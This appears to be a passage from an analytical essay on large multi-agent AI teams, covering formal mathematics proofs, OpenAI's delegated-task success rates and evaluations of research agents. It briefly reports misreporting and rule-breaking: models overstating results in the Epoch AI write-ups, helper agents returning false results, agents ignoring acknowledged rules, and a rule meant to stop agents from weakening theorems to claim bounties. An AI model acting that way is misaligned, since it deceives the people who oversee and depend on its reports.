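The study also compares the effect of the arrangement with that of the model. The best arrangement scored 44% higher than the worst, while the strong models differed by about 14% at most. But this result depends on which models are compared. In a different test with fixed structures and a wider range of models, the best model scored 174% higher than the worst.

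Increasing the team from 64 to 256 agents did not improve results on the study's easiest tasks, which had three to five steps and no dependencies. Average quality was 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256, a difference well within random variation, although the larger team cost 4.6 times as much. About 45% of the 256 agents chose not to take part. Scores on these tasks were already close to the maximum of 1. There was much more room for improvement on the hardest tasks, where the interests of different departments conflicted and teams of 32 and 64 agents averaged only 0.614, but the 256-agent team was not tested on them.

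## Large agent teams on problems with checkable answers

The strongest evidence for very large teams on problems much harder than Dochkina's comes from mathematics, where a program can check whether a proof is correct.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids such as air and water. The Millennium Prize problem is to determine whether motion that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions. The task in A and B is to prove that the motion stays smooth, and in C and D that it can break down.

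The agents proved C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how:

1. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems, using a new internal model that was still in training. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group.
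2. Different groups received different versions of each problem. On Navier–Stokes, some tried to prove that the motion stays smooth and others that it breaks down.
3. One of the easier problems asked the same question about fluids without viscosity (internal friction), which obey the Euler equations. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of it in about 50 hours.
4. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. When a further trained version of the model became available, they switched to it.
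5. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and wrote new prompts based on them. The group that found the proof, which had roughly 10,000 agents, received this help.
6. The agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

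People chose the problems, decided where to concentrate the agents, and carried ideas between groups. The OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared carrying ideas between groups to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). OpenAI says that the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results, so people seem to have supplied direction but little or no mathematics.

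In this account, the formal check came only after the agents had a proof. During the search, they presumably had to judge one another's partial results by reading the arguments and running calculations, which is much less reliable than a formal check.

OpenAI counts about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages for Navier–Stokes. Divided among 10,000 agents, that is 13 million tokens and 270 messages each, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. These totals may include smaller groups that failed. The agents evidently did most of their work between messages. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second without a break would need about 41 years to produce 130 billion tokens.

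OpenAI has been vague about the cost, which its executives put in the "millions of dollars" (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion output tokens for all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. Navier–Stokes would account for $6.5 million of that. These estimates leave out input tokens, and OpenAI used a more capable model whose running costs are unknown.

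### What the agents can take credit for

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had already developed a way to build a singularity by combining infinitely many layers, each a smooth solution by itself. But the prize also requires the external force on the fluid to be smooth, and in their construction it wasn't. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's work relied heavily on this strategy and that the agents appear to have supplied the missing step.

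A rumour about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic prompted OpenAI's effort. They had solved the Euler problem for a fluid with an external force. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts they had put into Codex. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. But it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If that data did help, the pair would deserve some of the credit that now goes to the model, but this wouldn't change how much the 10,000 agents added to what the model could do.

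As a rough comparison, Buckmaster and Alpöge, two expert mathematicians, got a closely related result with weaker models and without thousands of agents, though they took much longer. According to Willison, they spent almost a year on the problem and mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude.

### Statements as interfaces

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. This lets agents divide a long proof into smaller theorems, called lemmas, and prove them separately.

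A simple example is the theorem that the square of every odd number is one more than a multiple of 8. An odd number has the form 2k + 1, and (2k + 1)² − 1 = 4k(k + 1). If k(k + 1) is always even, the right-hand side is a multiple of 8. One agent can therefore prove the theorem assuming that k(k + 1) is always even, while another proves this lemma. Neither needs to read the other's proof, as long as both use exactly the same statement of the lemma.

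The agents hand off work through the statement. Lean compares the statements exactly, so the statement can't become weaker along the way, as the requirements did in Sun and colleagues' experiments. If the second agent's proof contains a mistake, Lean rejects the proof, so the mistake doesn't spread.

Other mistakes can still waste a lot of work. Suppose the first agent wrote that k(k + 1) is always a multiple of 4. Lean would accept the first agent's proof, because the theorem follows from that lemma too. But the lemma is false (k = 1 gives 2), so the second agent would waste its time trying to prove it. A wrong definition can be worse, because Lean may accept everything. If somebody defined "odd" so that only the number 1 qualified, the agents could prove the theorem, but the result would be worthless because it would cover only that number. As Quanta Magazine notes, people still have to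 check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Formalising it meant writing out every step that human readers can fill in for themselves, along with a great deal of background mathematics that was not yet in Lean. Mathematicians expected this to take years.

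Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days in August 2026. They used about six billion output tokens and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. The output alone would cost about $240,000 at the $40 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for a later model, Claude Fable 5.2.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of all the theorem statements and records which ones depend on which. Each statement is a "card", and the work went roughly like this:

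1. An agent posts a card with a statement that some larger proof needs.
2. Other agents usually check whether the statement is true before anyone tries to prove it.
3. An agent picks an open card and searches the platform for existing results that it can use.
4. The agent writes a proof, which may rely on further cards. The platform checks the proof against the statements on those cards, whether or not anyone has proved them yet.
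5. Once agents have proved every card beneath a theorem, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

The second step mattered because Lean gives no warning when a statement is false. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma that passed one review on the last day. Another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first reviewer had only argued about. No agent had yet written a proof that relied on the lemma.

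People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and no other Lean. They occasionally set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. But the agents had a published, simplified version of Wiles's proof to follow, and they adapted 106 files from earlier projects by mathematicians. The agents had to find most of the smaller lemmas themselves, but the main division of the problem came from people.

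The final proof contains 29,511 theorems, which form about 435 million pairs. Nobody had to check that every pair was compatible, because each proof only had to match the statements it used. Lean also kept errors from building up along the chain by checking each proof once, whereas MAKER needed several votes per step. Without checks, 99.99% accuracy per theorem would give only about a 5% chance that all the theorems were right.

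After the run, the team recompiled everything outside the platform. Two independent tools then checked the result, and one of them confirmed that the agents had proved the intended theorem.

The agents still duplicated a lot of work. In an assessment that Anthropic published with the proof, Claude reported that about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The proof is also fragile. After an update to Lean and its main library, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. Exact statements let the agents work without reading one another's proofs, but the resulting proof is much longer and harder to maintain than it needs to be.

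DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, concludes that the environment agents work in matters as much as the model. Members of the laboratory helped build Prove2Me, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the failed attempts do suggest that these agents needed a shared record. Those attempts still produced about 7% of the final proof, not counting automatically generated lines.

A later run makes it less clear how specialised the environment has to be. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of the theorem with general tools and a shared database. The run took 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), so it was almost nine times as fast as the first. The model, the number of agents and the software had all changed, so we can't tell how much each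 contributed. In both successful runs, the agents had a shared record of the project, which may be the most important part of the scaffold.

### The finite simple groups in 24 days

In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations that can follow one another and be undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, much as molecules break down into atoms, and the classification of finite simple groups lists them all. The original proof, by about 100 mathematicians, runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to formalise it.

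| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | Dozens |
| Time | 11 days | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 43.1 million |
| Plan at the start | A published account of the proof | A blueprint of the proof, written for the agents |
| Direction during the work | Occasional priorities | Continuing direction by staff |

People were more involved than in the Fermat project. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, some mathematicians and some engineers. According to *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, the project consisted of 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

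The same article reports that the work turned up 34 major logical errors in the published proof. The most serious was a false claim in a 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon worked with the project to find another way to prove the result, which required a new theorem.

This shows how exact statements can limit the damage from a mistake. The rest of the classification depends on the statement of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, not its proof, so a new proof could replace the faulty one without changes to the results that use the theorem. If the theorem had been false, the agents would have had to revisit all of those results.

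### Four agents and a market for lemmas

*Agent Hunt* (Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban, 2026) describes a much smaller project and shows how agents can divide this kind of work without a manager. Four agents, running on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, formalised about 200 pages of a textbook on algebraic topology, the branch of mathematics that uses algebra to study shapes. A program called Megalodon checked their proofs, as Lean does in the larger projects.

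First, a single agent spent about eight hours writing 230 definitions and 393 theorem statements without proofs. It also estimated how hard each theorem would be to prove, which set the theorem's bounty in simulated money. The four agents then competed for the bounties. An agent could reserve a theorem for 24 hours by paying 10% of the bounty. If another agent proved the theorem in the meantime, the bounty still went to the agent that had reserved it. Agents could also invent lemmas and offer bounties for them. They could not change the original definitions or statements, since an agent might otherwise make a theorem easier and collect the bounty.

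The agents cooperated to some extent. Alice proved that the fundamental group, a central object in the book, is a group. The proof used two results that had earned Bob bounties and 11 small theorems that Bob had written without one. But an agent that offered a bounty for a lemma often proved the lemma itself. The agent offering the bounty claimed it in 39% of cases and another agent did in 16%, while 44% of these bounties were still open at the end.

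The rules also caused problems. Bob once had an almost complete proof of 3,716 lines but had already reserved the maximum of ten theorems, so Alice finished the proof and took the bounty. Charlie ran the wrong version of the checker and collected bounties for wrong theorems until the researchers reset Charlie's balance. Prices were sometimes badly wrong. For example, Charlie wrote 800 lines for an exercise that paid ten tokens.

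In two days and 15 hours, the agents added about 102,000 lines at an estimated cost of $150. That is 39,000 lines a day, compared with about 7,000 for a single agent on an earlier part of the same book. The four agents were 5.6 times as fast as one, but splitting the work perfectly among four equally fast agents would make them only four times as fast. Something else must also have differed, such as the models, the material or how continuously the agents ran. Brown and colleagues call the comparison rough.

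Wrong definitions also caused problems. The opening agent had defined cosine and sine as a pair of functions that meet a short list of conditions. But a function that is always 1 and another that is always 0 also meet those conditions, so the definition didn't pick out the right pair. This was not an error the checker could detect. The four agents never proved a standard result about the fundamental group of the circle, and the researchers suspect that this definition was part of the reason. Their proof of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem depended on the missing result and so remained incomplete.

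### The team's share and the model's share

These projects show that a large team can succeed despite the many possible interactions between its agents. Formal proofs are nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, because a lemma affects the rest of the proof only through its statement. Similarly, agents in Anthropic's experiments worked together efficiently when they could treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, and had more trouble as equals with no clear hierarchy.

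It is much harder to say what a team achieved that one agent couldn't have, because nobody has published a comparison with a single agent that used the same amount of computation. DAPLab says the Fermat proof was too large and interconnected for any single agent. That may be true of an agent that has to keep the project in its context window. But one agent with access to Prove2Me could in principle prove the cards one after another, since each proof needs only the statements beneath it. At 100 tokens a second, that agent would take almost two years to write six billion tokens, so the team's clearest contribution was to finish in 11 days.

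The failed Fermat attempts provide some evidence that the scaffold contributed separately from the model, because a team of agents made little progress until it had a shared graph. They don't show whether a team does better than a single agent, since both the failed and the successful attempts used several agents. The classification project provides even less evidence, because the effect of direction from Axiom's staff can't be separated from the effects of the agents and the model. *Agent Hunt* includes a single-agent comparison, but the two projects differed in too many ways for it to measure the effect of adding agents.

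Navier–Stokes is the hardest case to judge. Formalisation follows an existing proof, so most of the necessary steps are known to exist. In a search for a new proof, nobody knows which approach will work, and thousands of agents can try many approaches at once. A single agent working for 41 years might try just as many, or it might keep returning to the same few ideas. Brown's estimate of less than 10% for the multi-agent system doesn't show which would happen.

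The Euler result at least shows that about 100 agents with an early version of the same model could solve a major problem in two days. OpenAI could test what the other 9,900 agents added on Navier–Stokes by giving 100 agents the same total computation, which would take them about a year at the same speed. The test would need a model that had never read the solution, which gets harder to arrange now that the proof is public.

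## Agents in open-ended research and everyday work

A program can check whether a proof is correct, but most research and office work has no such automatic check. Someone has to judge whether an experiment was worth running or a finding is new. When an agent fails at this work, the cause may be poor judgement in the reasoning core, a weakness in a module such as memory or perception, or information lost between them. Only some of the evidence distinguishes between these causes.

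### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

OpenAI's researchers hand much of their daily work to coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, gives the company's latest estimates of how often the agents succeed. The table shows the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

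| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded on the longer tasks more often than Ord's constant failure rate predicts. If the longer tasks take twice as long, a 46% success rate on the shorter ones implies 0.46² = 21% on the longer ones, but the agents reached 35%, perhaps because researchers hand over a long task only when they expect the agent to manage it.

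These rates are still lower than METR's time horizons would suggest. With a 27-hour horizon and a constant failure rate, an agent should complete about 93% of three-hour tasks. Naam noticed a similar gap in OpenAI's earlier figures, where models needed human help on much shorter tasks than coding benchmarks suggested. METR's longest horizons are for tasks with checkable answers, while a researcher's request may leave out things the agent needs to know. OpenAI's measure is also stricter in that a task needing a single correction doesn't count as unaided.

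Agents' success varied widely by type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding tasks. Inference code is the software that runs a finished model for its users.

A likely reason agents do better at monitoring training runs than at writing inference code is that monitoring repeats a few familiar steps, while inference code has to fit into a large existing system and be fast as well as correct. Ease of checking is a less likely explanation, because a programmer can run and test inference code, whereas deciding whether a training run looks healthy takes some judgement. These two percentages alone don't show whether a coding task failed because the model reasoned badly, never opened the right file, or lost an instruction when the scaffold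 summarised its history.

### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI described its method in a September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent classified researchers' sessions by whether the task succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Research acceleration*, OpenAI randomly sampled 2% of conversations from January to July. The November estimates presumably come from a similar method.

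The September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could change the success rate considerably. If only 60 of 100 tasks had a clear outcome and agents succeeded at 46% of those, or about 28, the success rate over all 100 could be anywhere from 28% to 68%, depending on the other 40. Open-ended research probably has more uncertain outcomes than debugging does, so the figures are a weaker guide to how well agents do at it.

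The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks also changed during the year. If researchers delegated only monitoring and inference code, and agents' success rates stayed at 79% and 25% respectively, raising the share of monitoring from 20% to 50% would lift the average success rate from 36% to 52%. The increase would come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, not from better agents.

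In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Counting only unaided successes would therefore have cut the success rate on those tasks by more than half. A person who notices a wrong turn is acting as a verifier, so the agents still depended on human verifiers for most of their longer successes at that time.

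### More tokens than experiments

At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. This growth fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. By October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day.

Research output grew much less than token use. According to Naam, token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. OpenAI's September report gives neither ratio, but it supports the general picture. It says that agent use grew rapidly and that experiments per active experimenter in August were at their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. It adds that OpenAI's computing capacity also grew significantly, so agents may not account for all of the increase in experiments.

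The contrast is weaker evidence of poor returns than it looks. The median researcher used agents only modestly at the start of the year, and growth from a small base produces large ratios. Experiments also need computing capacity that agents can't supply. And agents do useful work that doesn't show up in a count of experiments. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, which OpenAI links to the agents' skill at troubleshooting, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements.

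Amdahl's law gives one rough way to interpret the 1.6-fold increase. If agents did their part of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, their part would have been 1 − 1/1.6 = 37.5% of the work. The rest would include deciding what to try, which OpenAI says people still do, and waiting for experiments to run. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

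METR tried to measure how AI assistance affected the rate of AI progress at Anthropic. It found that the company's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But The Rundown AI notes that this wasn't a controlled experiment, and gains on such tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

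OpenAI researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Both the complaints and the insights concern the language model at the core more than the tools around it. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents.

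### Good engineering, rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, called a shadow evaluation. The team gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers, then had researchers who had written those papers grade the results as conference reviewers. Because the papers were unpublished, the agent couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online. The graders had also spent months on the same questions.

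One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain type of model no longer resemble the data it started with. A Claude Opus 4.8 agent worked on each question in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model calls, rented processors for experiments, web access and helper agents, and could send drafts to several AI reviewers.

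The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and one of them repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors gave the finished papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents began with reasonable hypotheses that resembled the authors' early ideas, but tested these on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but settled on the first after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and then argued that the detector it was supposed to design couldn't exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

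The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that Kirgis and colleagues later made. But it listed the serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Language models in planning loops had a similar problem, since a verifier's criticism helps only if the model can propose something better. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell how good the reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done as well.

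Their logs make it possible to trace many of the problems to a part of the system, at least roughly.

| Problem | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Dropping ideas after weak tests and never starting again | The core. The agents could start helpers with a clean context, but rarely used them to try a new approach |
| Adding caveats instead of redesigning experiments | The core. The AI reviewer had already identified the faults |
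| Breaking earlier rules about length and exploration time | Memory, at least in part. The agents first acknowledged these rules and later ignored them |
| False results from helpers, five times | The helpers. The orchestrator had instructions to check their work and caught all five |
| Restarts after a software bug, 19 times in two runs | The scaffold. The run with 14 restarts went about as badly as the run with five |

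Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and most of the same failures recurred. This is good evidence that OpenClaw wasn't the main cause. The new agent did somewhat better, finding a dataset with real changes, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

Both OpenClaw agents had left more than half of their money for model calls unspent, so the new scaffold in the repeat restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. This corrected the early stopping, but not the agent's poor planning of its resources. GPT-5.6 Sol spent all $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper.

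Using a model to improve the scaffold was not much more successful. After the trial runs, Claude Fable 5 read the logs and rewrote the scaffold's instructions. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, much as the research agents had done with their experiments. Turning on extended reasoning in the core helped more. The trial runs had used Opus 4.8 without it, and their papers were much less readable and engaged less with earlier research than those from runs with it.

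A longer memory may not help if the language model at the core draws the wrong lessons. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI test in which Opus 4.8 and other leading models played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they had learned, but none improved.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The agents also had to produce a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had failed. Some members of the team had publicly doubted that runaway AI self-improvement is near, which they disclose as a possible bias. The coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, had poor judgment, or became fixed on their first ideas. All three would be failures of the core, but they might need different remedies.

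*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, also gives the agent a research direction from an original paper's author. When agents choose their own questions, a weak paper may come from a poor idea, poor execution or both. Supplying the direction removes the uncertainty about the idea. *Into the Unknown* warns that a paper can seem sound even if nobody ran its experiments as described. Kirgis and colleagues checked for this and found no misreported experiments in the final papers.

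The result was very different when the goal was clear. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, the older Opus 4.6 built an iPhone app in OpenClaw and released it by itself. An app has to work, which the agent can check by running it, whereas a research paper can be free of errors and still not be worth publishing.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI set a narrower problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Two models each had to invent a method for training AI systems that was as good as a recent one, which people had developed and the models had not seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. The improvement from a new method is easy to measure, but the model still has to come up with the idea.

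GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its score may be weak evidence of what such a model could do.

Since both models could run experiments and measure the outcome, they had much of what a verifier provides. They seem to have lacked a good enough idea. But two newer models that already knew of the human method did better but still didn't fully solve the task, so knowing the idea wasn't enough either. Turning it into a working method takes many smaller choices, and the scores don't distinguish a poor choice by the core from a fault in the code or tools around it.

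### Who directed the enzyme search?

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, or more than two years of continuous work for a single agent.

A database is easy to divide among agents because they can examine different sequences without knowing much about one another's work. Deciding what to look for and whether a match matters is harder. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

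The origin of the idea is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

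In a search like this, a hint that narrowed a million candidate sequences to a thousand would remove 99.9% of the work before the first agent started. If people supplied such a hint, the agents mainly contributed speed. If the agents identified the promising sequences themselves, the core did something closer to what the research agents in the other tests failed to do. The public accounts don't show which happened, and they include no comparison with a single agent or with an ordinary search program that had the same instructions.

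### Controlling a body

A robot needs modules that a coding agent doesn't, to perceive where things are and to turn decisions into movement. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes.

That is impressive for a model that also writes software and proves theorems. It supports the weak form of the systems route, since a general core can evidently control a robot body as one more module. But the success rate is far below what most physical jobs require. A robot that succeeds 61% of the time at each of five independent jobs will complete all five about 8% of the time.

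The average could also arise in two quite different ways. The model might nearly always succeed at six of the tasks and nearly always fail at the other four, or it might succeed at each about six times in ten. Retrying would help much only in the second case, and only if the robot hadn't broken anything on an earlier attempt.

The overall score doesn't show which part failed either. Suppose the robot knocks over a cup it was supposed to pick up. Perception failed if the model misjudged the cup's position. The core failed if it decided to lift before the hand had closed. If the model gave the right command but the controller moved the arm too fast, the connection between the core and the body failed.

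In a simulation, researchers can tell whether a robot's failure comes from perception, control or the model's choice of movements, because they know exactly where every object is. They could give the model the true positions and see which failures disappear, then replace the controller with one that carries out every command perfectly. If the robot still knocks a cup over, the model is choosing the wrong movements.
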